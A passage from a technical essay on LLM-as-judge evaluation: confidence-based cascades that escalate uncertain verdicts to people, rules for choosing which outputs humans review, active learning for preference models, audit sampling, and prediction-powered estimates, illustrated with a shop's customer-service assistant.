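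The second test used conversations from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo judged all the pairs and agreed with people on about 78% of them. The cascade covered 79.1% of the pairs and agreed with people on over 80% of those, with the two cheaper models giving 88.1% of its verdicts. A cascade without any GPT-4 model also reached 80% agreement, for about an eighth of GPT-4 Turbo's cost, but it covered only 68.3% of the pairs. These comparisons somewhat favor the cascades, because GPT-4 Turbo also had to judge the hard pairs that they skipped.

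Adding simulated annotators can eliminate the savings. With a target of 85%, going from one to five raised coverage from 60.9% to 63.2%, but also raised the cost from 0.66 to 2.85 times that of a single GPT-4 Turbo call per pair.

The skipped pairs were harder for people too. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each of 600 pairs. On average, 90% of the labels matched the majority on pairs the judges decided, compared with 82% on those they skipped. This supports the confidence measure, since the judges weren't just skipping pairs of similar answers. But it weakens the assumption that a review is always right, because reviewers are sent the cases they find difficult. A second reviewer is more useful on these cases than on ordinary answers.

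### Two successors and a harder case

SCOPE replaces the upper bound with a running balance. For a 10% target, each accepted verdict that matches the reference label adds 0.1, and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.9. The evaluator chooses the lowest confidence threshold that leaves a balance of at least 1. The shop's 250 outputs with 21 disagreements failed the *Trust or Escalate* test, but their balance is 22.9 − 18.9 = 4, so SCOPE would accept them. It would allow up to 24 disagreements.

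SCOPE lets more machine verdicts stand because its guarantee is weaker. With a δ of 0.1, *Trust or Escalate* guarantees that at least nine out of ten calibration sets will give a threshold that meets the target error rate. SCOPE guarantees only that the error rate will be within the target on average over all the calibration sets a team might draw, so it may exceed the target with the one set the team actually uses.

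In Badshah and colleagues' tests with a 10% target, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, so many individual runs probably exceeded the target. Coverage depended on the task. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest of the four judges, covered 94% of pairs on the first version of RewardBench, 58% on Chatbot Arena and 54% on MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, its coverage rose to 95% with a 20% target and fell to 7% with a 5% target, which would leave people to judge nearly all the pairs.

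When a judge is unsure, it may just lack information, so it can look for more before abstaining. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies this idea to a judge that checks answers to factual questions. The judge first relies on its own knowledge. If its confidence is too low, it searches the web and tries again with the top three results. A second threshold determines whether the new verdict stands.

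With errors limited to 20% of accepted verdicts, searching raised Qwen3-8B's coverage from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 40% to 85% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The gains were smaller when the answers came from a stronger model. A 20% limit is loose, though, and with a 5% limit, no judge covered more than 2% of either set. Searching also made the judge less sure in 14% to 29% of cases, which is why the second threshold is needed.

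The formal guarantee also has a gap, because the proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, while the method searches many pairs and keeps the one with the highest coverage, which favours pairs that did well by luck. Error rates stayed within the target in every set-up the team tested, and the paper includes a stricter version that corrects for the search. For the main results, a language model produced the reference labels by comparing each answer with a stored one, so the guarantee is about agreement with that model. No people reviewed the cases left over.

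The confidence measures above become less reliable when a judge has to pick the best of many answers. *Trust or Escalate* assumes that disagreement becomes rarer as confidence rises. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* by comparing agreement at 20 confidence thresholds. When the judge Qwen2.5-72B chose among 5 candidate summaries, the higher threshold had lower agreement in 14% of the pairs of thresholds. With 20 candidates, this rose to 34%, compared with the 50% expected from random ordering. The judge divides its probability among all the candidates, so low confidence may only mean that there were many of them.

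Their remedy is to make a shortlist first. The calibration set shows how many of the judge's top choices are needed to include the human favourite, say, 95% of the time. The judge then picks one answer from the shortlist or abstains. If that choice is also right 95% of the time when the favourite is on the shortlist, overall agreement is at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. To get this figure, the team also has to assume that high confidence doesn't make the shortlist more likely to miss the favourite. In the test with 20 summaries, only 2% of the threshold pairs were in the wrong order when the judge chose from the shortlist.

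### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees assume that new outputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set. The assumption can fail even if the judge and the assistant stay the same.

Suppose 80% of the verdicts the shop accepts are about deliveries, with an error rate of 2.5%, and 20% are about refunds, with an error rate of 30%. The overall error rate is 8%, within a 10% target. After the holidays, the refund share rises to 40%. The judge's error rate on each kind of question is unchanged, but its overall error rate is now 13.5%.

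In the example, the guarantee also never protected the refund customers. The shop could set a separate threshold for refunds, but it would need enough labelled refund answers to calibrate it, and people would probably have to check most refund answers. *CS-WCP* (2026), which develops a method for handling changes in the mix of groups, also warns that a statistical guarantee of this kind doesn't show that a judge is accurate or unbiased.

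Some changes do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one set of chatbots and tested it on answers from others. With an 85% target, coverage fell from 63.2% to 55.4%, but the cascade still met the target in 91% of runs. However, both sets of chatbots answered questions from the same site. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* repeated its web searches for two question sets three months later. More than half of the top results had changed, but error rates stayed within their targets and coverage moved by at most six points.

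Moving to a new kind of task is riskier. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent work in which guarantees failed on new datasets unless the evaluator verified them again. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies of judges' confidence hadn't tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. So after any change to its refund policy, assistant or judge, the shop should start its recheck with a fresh calibration set.

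The guarantee also cannot be better than the labels, because it only limits how often the judge disagrees with the human majority. If the majority is wrong about 5% of the accepted answers and the judge disagrees with the majority on 10% of them, the judge could be wrong about 15%. If a polite answer includes an invented deadline and both the reviewers and the judge miss it, the answer counts as a success.

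### Cascades in use

Walmart uses a cascade to rate how well advertised products match shoppers' searches, on a five-point scale. Rokon, Desai and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoRelAnnotator* that it has produced over 150 million labels since 2024. Walmart's three trained annotators produce about 3,000 labels a day at 50 cents each, so having them do the same work would have cost $75 million and taken 50,000 working days.

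The cascade has three models of increasing size, all fine-tuned on 1.2 million labelled examples. If none is confident enough, the cascade uses their majority vote.

| Source of the label | Share of labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | 74.5% | 91.2% |
| Middle model | 12.5% | 86.8% |
| Largest model | 5.9% | 84.5% |
| Vote of all three | 7.1% | 79.2% |

The cascade's overall accuracy is 89.1%, compared with 88.9% for the largest model alone, and its computing cost is half as much. It therefore saves money without making the labels noticeably better. Human annotators agree with one another 89% of the time. Most of the accuracy comes from the fine-tuning, since GPT-4 without fine-tuning scored 68.2%.

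It can make sense to let the models vote on cases they are unsure about instead of sending them to people. These cases are 7.1% of 150 million, so human review would require over 10 million labels and cost more than $5 million. Even perfect reviewers would raise overall accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points, because around 60% of the errors are confident verdicts from the smallest model, and reviewers would never see those verdicts.

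Rokon and colleagues correct each model's confidence separately for each of the five ratings, because the models are overconfident when they give the highest and lowest ratings and underconfident in the middle. This was 0.6 points more accurate than the best single correction. They refit the corrections every quarter on 50,000 recent labels because they found that accuracy drops unnoticed when the corrections are outdated.

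A cascade can improve accuracy more when the next rater is much stronger than the first. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, paired a small preference model with DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that reasons at length. The preference model compares two answers directly and sends the pairs least like its own training data to DeepSeek-R1.

| Share of RM-Bench pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, least familiar pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
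|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending the judge chosen pairs was clearly better than sending it random ones, though much of the improvement came from using the judge more. The judge also took longer on the chosen pairs, so the advantage for the same computing time is a little smaller than it appears in the table.

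A preference model may give two answers equal chances because people are split between them or because it has never seen anything similar. Unlike the confidence measures above, the method from Xu, Lu and colleagues sends a pair to a stronger judge only when it is unfamiliar, since a stronger judge can't do much about a real split. The same distinction could save the shop some reviewing time. Asking another person whether a reply was too brief only adds an opinion, but a specialist can settle whether an unusual refund was allowed.

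Few studies test a cascade that ends in a person. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, built one for answering exam questions, in which a small model passes doubtful questions to a larger one, and the most uncertain go to a human expert. They choose the thresholds to minimise

P(wrong answer given) + λ_c × computing cost + λ_a × P(question goes to the expert)

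This is Chow's rule with an added penalty for computation. They set λ_a to 0.1, which makes the penalty for a referral a tenth of the penalty for an error, the same ratio as the shop's $2 and $20.

The small model, with 1 billion parameters, judged its own answers poorly. Having the larger model, with 8 billion, check them worked much better and took less computation than having it write new ones. On school science questions, this check gained more accuracy per unit of computation than switching to the larger model did, more than twice as much on the easier set and 38% more on the harder one. On two sets of medical questions, the check brought no clear gain, probably because the models' confidence was too unreliable there. Medicine is a field where people would most like to know when to call an expert.

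The experiment also assumed a perfect expert, since it used the stored correct answer in place of a human's. The system adjusted its thresholds as it ran, using the answers to the questions it had referred to the expert. It received no feedback on the questions it answered itself, so it could not learn from its confident mistakes.

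## Which outputs should people see?

At two minutes per answer, one reviewer can read about 240 of the shop's 10,000 answers in an eight-hour day. The shop could pick the answers its judge is least confident about, but other ways of choosing can produce a completely different set.

### Six selection rules

Suppose three LLM judges each estimate the chance that an answer is good, and the shop has time to check only one of these four:

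| Answer | Judges' estimates | Average | Similar to answers people have labelled? | Cost of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: apology for a late parcel | 50%, 52%, 54% | 52% | Yes | $5 |
| B: refund to a gift card | 20%, 65%, 95% | 60% | Yes | $20 |
| C: question about a product launched yesterday | 96%, 97%, 98% | 97% | No | $20 |
| D: whether a snack contains nuts | 88%, 90%, 92% | 90% | Yes | $1,000 |

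The smallest-margin rule picks A. The margin is the gap between the chances of the two most likely verdicts, here 52% and 48%. If those chances are about right, a reviewer will overturn nearly half of such verdicts, so reviewers using this rule correct the most verdicts per hour of reading. The rule never selects wrong verdicts that were given a high chance of being right.

Entropy measures how evenly a judge spreads its probability over the possible verdicts. It is the sum of −p ln p, where p is each verdict's probability. With only two verdicts, the highest-entropy rule picks the same answers as the smallest-margin rule, but with three or more it may not. Suppose a judge gives "good", "minor fault" and "serious fault" probabilities of 48%, 47% and 5% for one answer, and 40%, 30% and 30% for another. The first has the smaller margin (1 point compared with 10), but the second has the higher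 entropy (1.09 compared with 0.86). Entropy is therefore better for finding answers for which most verdicts remain plausible, including a serious fault.

A rule based on disagreement among several judges or preference models picks B. Disagreement can expose a mistake that one judge makes confidently, as long as the others don't all make it too, so adding similar judges helps little.

If the shop looks for novelty, meaning answers unlike any that people have labelled, it would pick C. Software can measure novelty by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. All three judges are confident about C, but they may all lack information about the new product. Looking for novelty helps catch these shared gaps, though it also turns up harmless oddities, such as a customer who writes in verse.

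Ranking by severity means multiplying the chance of an error by its cost. That gives $100 for D, $8 for B, $2.40 for A and 60 cents for C. This suits a shop whose worst mistakes cost far more than its typical ones. But the shop has to guess the cost before anyone reads the answer, usually from the topic or the amount of money involved.

Random choice gives all four answers the same chance of being picked. It is an inefficient way to find bad answers but the simplest way to learn how often the judge is wrong overall. It also takes little effort, and the other rules have often done little or no better, even at the jobs they were designed for.

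### Doubt that a label can remove

Answers A and B look about equally doubtful on average, but a preference model would probably learn more from a label on B. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Reducible (epistemic) uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can remove it. Irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from randomness in the labels. With human preferences, much of that randomness is disagreement between people.

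In the earlier example, the shop's customers chose the short reply over the detailed one 58% of the time. A preference model that already predicts 58% will learn nothing from more labels on such pairs, but the smallest-margin rule will keep sending those pairs to people because the prediction is close to 50%.

Several models together can help to separate the two kinds. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, describe a rule called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which picks the outputs whose labels should tell the most about which version of a model is right. In its simplest form, it splits the total uncertainty like this:

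entropy of the average estimate = average entropy of the separate estimates + disagreement

| Answer | Entropy of the average estimate | Average entropy of the three estimates | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

For A, each judge rates the answer a toss-up, as we would expect if people's opinions were divided. For B, two of the judges give fairly confident but opposite ratings, so at least one of them could be improved.

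The accuracy of this calculation depends on the set of judges. If all three lack the same relevant knowledge, their uncertainty will look irreducible when it isn't. Judges can also disagree because they weigh tone against correctness differently, as the judges in *JudgeProfile* did, and one more label won't resolve that disagreement.

Where people disagree is fairly predictable. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined pairs on which annotators disagreed and listed length, format, personal taste and refusals among the causes. But a model's uncertainty is a poor guide to where people will disagree. On image-labelling benchmarks, *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55 between model uncertainty and human disagreement, and most of the images that people disagreed on still passed a confidence threshold. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other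 Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025), which compared 11 measures of difficulty across 29 models, also found that the items that are hard for models are not necessarily the ones people disagree on.

Reviewers would agree on some close calls and disagree on others, and the proportions probably vary from task to task. The shop could estimate its own proportions by giving 50 of its closest calls to two reviewers each. If the reviewers agree on 90% of them, people can see something the judge misses, and the labels are worth buying. If they agree on 55%, more labels would mostly reflect which reviewer was assigned.

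### Does choosing beat random selection?

Active learning means choosing which examples to label so that a model trains faster. Its results for preference models have been mixed from the start.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs from choices between pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. They trained three preference models at once, drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, and asked about those on which the models disagreed most. To compare this rule with random selection, they took labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. They called their rule "a crude approximation" and reported that it made performance worse in some tasks. By Gleave and Irving's count, it helped in about three quarters of the tasks. These conditions were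 favourable to the rule, because a program that follows the true score never gives conflicting labels.

Gleave and Irving tested the idea on language, using human choices between summaries of online posts. They repeatedly drew 16 pairs and picked one for their model to learn from, until it had 4,096 labels. They tried three rules for picking the pair. The first chose the pair the model rated closest to a tie, the second chose the pair on which a group of models disagreed most, and the third followed a randomly chosen model from the group. None of the three clearly beat random selection.

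To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labelers with a model whose exact probabilities they knew. The correlation between the group's disagreement and its actual error was 0.36 at best. They suspect that the models in the group were too alike, since they all started from the same language model. Most teams still build preference models this way, because starting from a trained language model saves far more labels than active learning does.

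The number of outputs to choose from also matters. In a small experiment with six people, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that choosing comparisons at random worked slightly better than choosing them by disagreement when picking 15 from one person's 100, but slightly worse when picking from all 600. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) recommends choosing pairs by expected information when the labelling budget is small. Together these suggest that selection helps most when a team has many outputs and few labels, as the shop does.

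Recent work has looked for better rules. Shen, Sun and Ton compared eight methods, including random choice, and got the best and steadiest results from a classical one called D-optimal design. It uses the features that the preference model computes just before its final score. If d is the difference between two answers' features, written as a column of numbers, and p is the predicted chance that the first answer wins, the pair contributes

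d dᵀ p(1 − p)

to a matrix that measures how much the labels will reveal about the model's final weights. The rule picks the set of pairs whose contributions add up to the matrix with the largest determinant. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even match but only 0.01 when one answer has a 99% chance of winning. Shen, Sun and Ton compare such a pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which says little about either player. The determinant also rewards variety, since it grows when the pairs differ from one another in many ways. The labels in this study came from existing preference models, so it doesn't show how the rule copes with people.

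*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) used recorded labels from a dataset of choices between helpful and harmless answers. D-optimal design did well early on but then stalled, while picking close calls started slowly and caught up. A method that combined the two signals did best throughout. This makes sense if a new model first needs to train on a wide range of answers and can learn from fine distinctions only later.

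In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) got a different result. For each question, they collected answers from 30 language models, used various rules to choose two, and had an LLM label the pair. They then used the labels to train a preference model and, separately, to fine-tune an assistant.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Preference model's score on RewardBench 2 | Assistant's average gain on four tests |
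|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 4.6 points |
| Greatest uncertainty about which is better | 58.7% | 1.6 points |
| Two answers that may both be the best | 51.4% | 2.3 points |
| Possible best with possible worst | 60.2% | 12.7 points |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 62.9% | 12.0 points |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of less than 2 points in the first column and 0.8 points in the second as noise. By that standard, picking uncertain pairs was no better than random choice for the preference model and worse for the assistant, while picking pairs with a large gap in quality helped both. With large-gap pairs, 5,000 to 10,000 labels produced a better assistant than 60,000 labels on random pairs. The reduction in labels was much smaller for preference models, which needed about 40,000 to match a model trained on the full set without active selection.

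Such lopsided pairs work well even though the formula for D-optimal design gives them very little weight. Melikidze and colleagues think labels are more reliable when there is a clear gap between the two answers than when both are strong. The formula doesn't account for this, and it also relies on the model's current predictions, which may be badly wrong early in training. The 30 language models also varied widely in quality, whereas the shop has one assistant, and most pairs of its answers are probably much closer in quality.

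But large gaps didn't help everywhere. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned assistants with up to 7 billion parameters directly on preferences, with no separate preference model. They compared random choice with a rule that picked the questions on which the assistant was least certain, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. On a harmlessness test with 12 combinations of assistant and AI judge, the rule and random choice each had the higher average win rate six times. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, random choice won for all three assistants, by as much as 85% to 66%.

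The selection rule did prevent some training failures. One small assistant lost an average of 10 to 12 points on general ability tests when it learned from random pairs under two of the weaker judges, because some runs collapsed. With the rule, its scores hardly changed.

Oh and colleagues also found that selection took 20 times as long, about 181 seconds per training cycle compared with 9. They consider the extra time hard to justify, and I agree when a cheap AI judge supplies the labels. But three minutes of computing costs very little compared with an oncologist's time, so even a small saving in labels could be worthwhile when oncologists supply them.

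Two other studies fit the same uneven pattern. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared active and random versions of five ways to estimate uncertainty. Three clearly gained from active selection, one did about equally well either way, and one did not gain. In simulated control tasks, *LEMUR* (2026) found only a modest gain from asking about the most uncertain pairs. The amount of behaviour each question covered mattered more.

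Random selection is therefore a sensible starting point for a team training a preference model. If labels are expensive, it is worth testing whether selecting for variety or clear gaps between outputs works better. The case for simply selecting the closest comparisons is weak.

### HyPER: choosing between a person and a machine

All of these methods are for choosing which pairs to label. A team can also label every pair and choose which labels should come from people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats choosing annotators and choosing comparisons as parts of the same design problem.

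*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes HyPER, a system for choosing which outputs people should see. Unusually, it predicts how good a preference model the whole mixture of human and machine labels would produce, rather than whether a person or a machine would be right about a particular pair of outputs.

1. The team collected a dataset called MultiPref, with more than 10,000 pairs of answers. Crowd workers and GPT-4, a 2023 model, both labelled every pair.
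2. They made many mixed versions of the dataset, each taking some labels from people and the rest from GPT-4. They trained a preference model on each mixture and recorded its score on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.
3. They fitted a second model to predict that score from the make-up of the mixture. Its inputs are counts of the pairs with human labels that have certain traits, such as a long question or two very similar answers.
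4. To route a new dataset, the system simulates many possible mixtures, predicts the score of each and selects the best. People then label the pairs that this mixture assigns to them, and the machine labels the rest.

The prediction model in the third step is a quadratic regression, which uses the counts, their squares and their products. This lets it account for diminishing returns. For example, the first 500 human labels on complicated questions may help more than the next 500. The fourth step needs very little computation, because it uses the regression to predict each score instead of training a preference model to measure it.

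The selected mixture produced preference models that scored 7% to 13% better on RewardBench than those trained on human or machine labels alone. *Hybrid preferences*, Miranda's (2024) summary of the project, reports that a mixture with about 37% human labels was enough to beat the fully human version of MultiPref. The approach also worked on datasets that the prediction model had not been trained on.

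Questions of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern gained the most from human labels. Miranda suggests that simple questions don't need a person, while the most complex may be at least as hard for people as for machines. If so, the hardest cases shouldn't always go to people. At the shop, a crowd worker could probably improve on the judge for a customer with two overlapping discounts, but not for a dispute over import tax, which needs a specialist.

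The size of the gain is less certain. When the same preference models picked the best of several answers on other benchmarks, the mixture's advantage was only 2% to 3%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that improvements on RewardBench from around 80 to above 90 didn't consistently carry over to newer tests. The best mixture also depends on who does the labelling. Today's AI judges are much stronger than GPT-4, so the right share of human labels for ordinary questions is probably lower now, but a team would need to collect new double labels to check.

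### Choosing outputs to test a judge

To learn how closely its judge's scores follow people's, the shop needs a small set of answers that represents the rest. A random set is representative on average, but one of only 20 answers can easily be unrepresentative.

*Metric Match* reduces this risk by using other LLMs as stand-ins for people. These LLMs score every answer, which shows how well the judge agrees with them across the whole collection. The program then draws 20 random sets of the required size and keeps the one where agreement is closest to that overall level. People score only that set. The idea is that a set that misrepresents the judge's agreement with other LLMs probably misrepresents its agreement with people too.

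*Metric Match* tested this on 75 combinations of judge and human-scored quality, using between 5 and 50 human-scored outputs. The estimates were on average 18.7% closer to the truth than those from random sets. When errors were averaged over 40 trials, the method had the smaller error in 84% of cases. In individual trials it had the smaller error only 54% of the time, and this is the figure that applies to a team that tests its judge once. With 50 outputs, the advantage in individual trials had nearly disappeared, with the method doing better in 47% to 53% of them, depending on the measure of agreement.

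The method is therefore most useful when people can score only a few outputs. It also depends on the other LLMs making different errors from the judge. If they all favor long answers, they will agree for a reason unrelated to people's judgments.

In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, four of the same researchers, including Unell and Dullerud, derived a limit on the number of labels such a test needs when it uses the intraclass correlation, a common measure that compares real differences between outputs with differences between raters. They also proposed seven ways to choose the outputs, and the best improved the precision of this measure by up to 41% over random choice.

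Both methods estimate how strongly two sets of scores correlate. A judge can have a high correlation and still pass far too many bad answers, so the shop also needs to measure the judge's errors directly.

### What flagged outputs can't show

Suppose again that 9,400 of the shop's answers reach the judge, which is confident about 8,500 and flags the other 900 for people to read. Suppose also that it is wrong about 270 of the flagged answers and 255 of the rest.

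| | Answers | Judge wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, read by people | 900 | 270 | 30% |
| Not flagged, unread | 8,500 | 255 | 3% |
| Total | 9,400 | 525 | 5.6% |

The reviewers find and correct 270 mistakes, but nobody sees the other 255, and the shop can't work out the judge's error rate from what its reviewers found. The 30% error rate among flagged answers is much higher than the judge's overall rate. Dividing the 270 known errors by all 9,400 answers gives 2.9%, which is much too low because this counts every unread verdict as right.

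Without further assumptions, the labels show only that the error rate is between 2.9% (if every unread verdict is right) and 93.3% (if every one is wrong). *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calls these limits identification bounds. Unlike an ordinary margin of error, which shrinks as the sample grows, these bounds wouldn't narrow if three people read each flagged answer.

Trends are misleading too. If an update makes the judge more confident, it may flag 500 answers instead of 900. Reviewers will then find fewer errors, so the shop's records will show an improvement even if the judge has become worse.

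Errors in outputs that people don't read can also be the ones that bias a result most. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) checked an AI model's labels on LinkedIn records. Among 350 records, people found 62 that the model had wrongly left unflagged and 8 that it had wrongly flagged. The wrongly unflagged records caused an estimated 91% of the bias in the final result, with a wide 90% interval of 58% to 99%. After the researchers added a rule based on location, the same kind of check found 28 wrongly unflagged records and 12 wrongly flagged ones, and the unflagged records' estimated share of the bias fell to 51%. Improving the classifier can therefore change the balance of errors, which people can detect only by labeling both flagged and unflagged records.

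### The audit sample

The remedy is an audit sample, a set of outputs that people label regardless of how the machine raters scored them. The shop's reviewers already read every flagged answer, so the audit only has to cover the rest. The shop draws 300 of the 8,500 unflagged answers at random, mixes them in with the reviewers' other work, and hides the judge's verdicts from the reviewers. Each answer takes two minutes to review, so the audit adds 10 hours to the 30 they already spend.

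If the reviewers find no errors, the judge's error rate on unflagged answers may still be above zero. When the true rate is r, the chance that 300 random answers contain no errors is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

so the shop can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of answers gives nearly the same result, and statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. A 1% rate would still mean 85 wrong verdicts among the 8,500. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 answers without an error, or 100 hours of reading.

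The limit rises with each error that the reviewers find:

| Errors in 300 answers | Observed rate | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

These limits apply only to errors that the reviewers would notice. If reviewers miss one bad verdict in five and find none in an audit of 300, the upper limit on the true rate is about 1.25%, not 1%.

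In the example above, with a true rate of 3%, the audit would find about 9 errors. The shop can combine this with the flagged answers by weighting each group's error rate by its size:

(900/9,400) × 30% + (8,500/9,400) × 3% = 5.6%

This is the correct overall rate, even if the judge's confidence isn't calibrated. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* explains, confidence only sorts the answers into groups, and the calculation works because answers are chosen at random within each group. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) also uses uncalibrated confidence to decide which labels people should check. On four labelling tasks, its error rates generally stayed close to the target, although the version that saved the most work somewhat exceeded it on one set of images.

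*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) gives a real example of an audit of cases that seemed settled. Its researchers used two rounds of LLM review to look for faulty tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. Experts decided 107 disputed tasks, which left 1,400 on which there was agreement. Reviewers then checked 90 of these without seeing the earlier labels, and found two errors. The sample deliberately included extra tasks of the kinds most likely to be wrong, so the plain rate of 2.2% was too high. Both errors came from a group of 149 tasks, of which the reviewers had checked 25, and weighting by group size gave

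(149/1,400) × (2/25) = 0.85%

or about 12 wrong labels. The researchers don't treat this as an upper limit, because groups with no observed errors may still contain some. The reviewers found none among 40 tasks that the LLMs had considered sound, for instance, but a clean sample of 40 is compatible with an error rate of up to 7%.

An audit can also help choose what people read next, because it finds confident errors that a rule based on doubt would miss. Liu and colleagues used known errors to build training data for their preference models. Whenever a model got a human-labelled pair wrong, however confidently, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from a large pool of public comparisons whose labels they had not yet verified. When the model got a pair right, they retrieved four similar pairs if its confidence was 60% and one if it was 95%. They had LLMs relabel the retrieved pairs, using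 similar human-labelled pairs as examples, and repeated the process eight times. The shop could use its audit errors the same way on a small scale. If six of the nine errors concern gift cards, its reviewers should read more answers about gift cards, even when the judge's confidence in them is high.

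## How do a few human labels correct many machine scores?

The human labels in an audit sample show how often a judge is wrong. They can also be used to correct the judge's estimate of an average, such as the share of the shop's answers that were good. The corrected estimate is usually more precise than one based on the labels alone. The gain in precision depends on the judge and is smallest for the systems that are hardest to evaluate.

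### Why agreement isn't enough

Kim objected to checking a judge against people once and then relying on it alone. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how far off the judge's average can be even when agreement is high. If a judge agrees with people on 90% of outputs and the true pass rate is 70%, the measured pass rate can be anywhere from 60%, if all the judge's errors are false rejects, to 80%, if they are all false accepts.

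Two systems could therefore be almost 20 points apart and still be ranked in the wrong order, if the judge wrongly passes outputs from the worse one and wrongly fails outputs from the better one. In general, an agreement rate of r guarantees the right order only when the true pass rates differ by more than 2(1 − r). Leading models often differ by only a point or two, so guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99%.

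That is the worst case, but a judge that is weaker than the systems it grades can come close to it. Suppose a judge grades answers to 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own answers, 84 of which are right. System A gets the same 84 right plus 4 more, and system B gets the same 84 right plus 10 more. The judge marks those extra right answers as wrong. It marks the systems' wrong answers as right, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match. It therefore gives A 96 points and B only 90, although the true scores are 88 and 94.

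Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this with real models. Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, answered 79% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When they used its answers as the answer key to rank the ten best models of July 2024, the order changed considerably but didn't reverse.

### The corrected average

Suppose the shop adopts a stricter standard and asks whether each answer fully solved the customer's problem. Its judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. The shop then draws another 200 at random, and the judge and the reviewers grade them separately.

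| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 134 | 22 | 156 |
| Judge fails | 6 | 38 | 44 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The judge passes 78% of these answers and people pass 70%, so the judge's pass rate seems to be 8 points too high. Subtracting 8 points from 80% gives a corrected pass rate of 72%.

This is a prediction-powered estimate, a name that comes from a 2023 paper in *Science* by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Let m be the machine's verdict and h the human one, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If N outputs have only machine verdicts and n outputs have both, the estimate is

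(average of m over the N outputs) + (average of h − m over the n outputs)

Both sets are random samples of the same kind of output, so the average of m has the same expected value in each. The estimate adds one of these averages and subtracts the other, so their expected values cancel, leaving the expected value of h. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the judge is.

The two sets are separate, so their variances add:

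variance = Var(m)/N + Var(h − m)/n

In the example, h − m is −1 for 22 answers, +1 for 6 and 0 for the other 172. Its variance is 28/200 − 0.08², or 0.1336. The variance of m is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. So

variance = 0.16/10,000 + 0.1336/200 = 0.000684

The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the random error, and here it is about 2.6 percentage points. The 200 human labels alone would give a pass rate of 70% with a standard error of 3.2 points. Reaching 2.6 points with human labels alone would take about 307 labels, which is the effective sample size. The judge's verdicts on 10,000 answers therefore add as much precision as about 107 extra human labels.

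The correction can also be seen as an adjustment to the human figure. The judge passes 80% of answers overall but only 78% of the 200, which suggests that the 200 were slightly worse than usual. The shop therefore raises the human figure by the same 2 points, from 70% to 72%. The judge's leniency doesn't matter because it affects both its figures equally.

As in an audit, the labelled answers have to be a random sample, and any mistakes the reviewers tend to make stay in the result.

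### Giving a weak judge less weight

With a poor judge, the plain correction can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. If the judge disagreed with people on 60 of the 200 answers, 30 in each direction, the standard error would be 3.9 points, compared with 3.2 without the judge, because the judge's mistakes would add more noise than its verdicts removed.

The remedy is to multiply the judge's contribution by a weight w:

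(average of h over the n outputs) + w × (average of m over the N outputs − average of m over the n outputs)

With w = 1 this is the estimate above, and with w = 0 it is the human average. Any fixed weight leaves it unbiased. The weight that gives the smallest variance is

w = Cov(h, m) / ((1 + n/N) Var(m))
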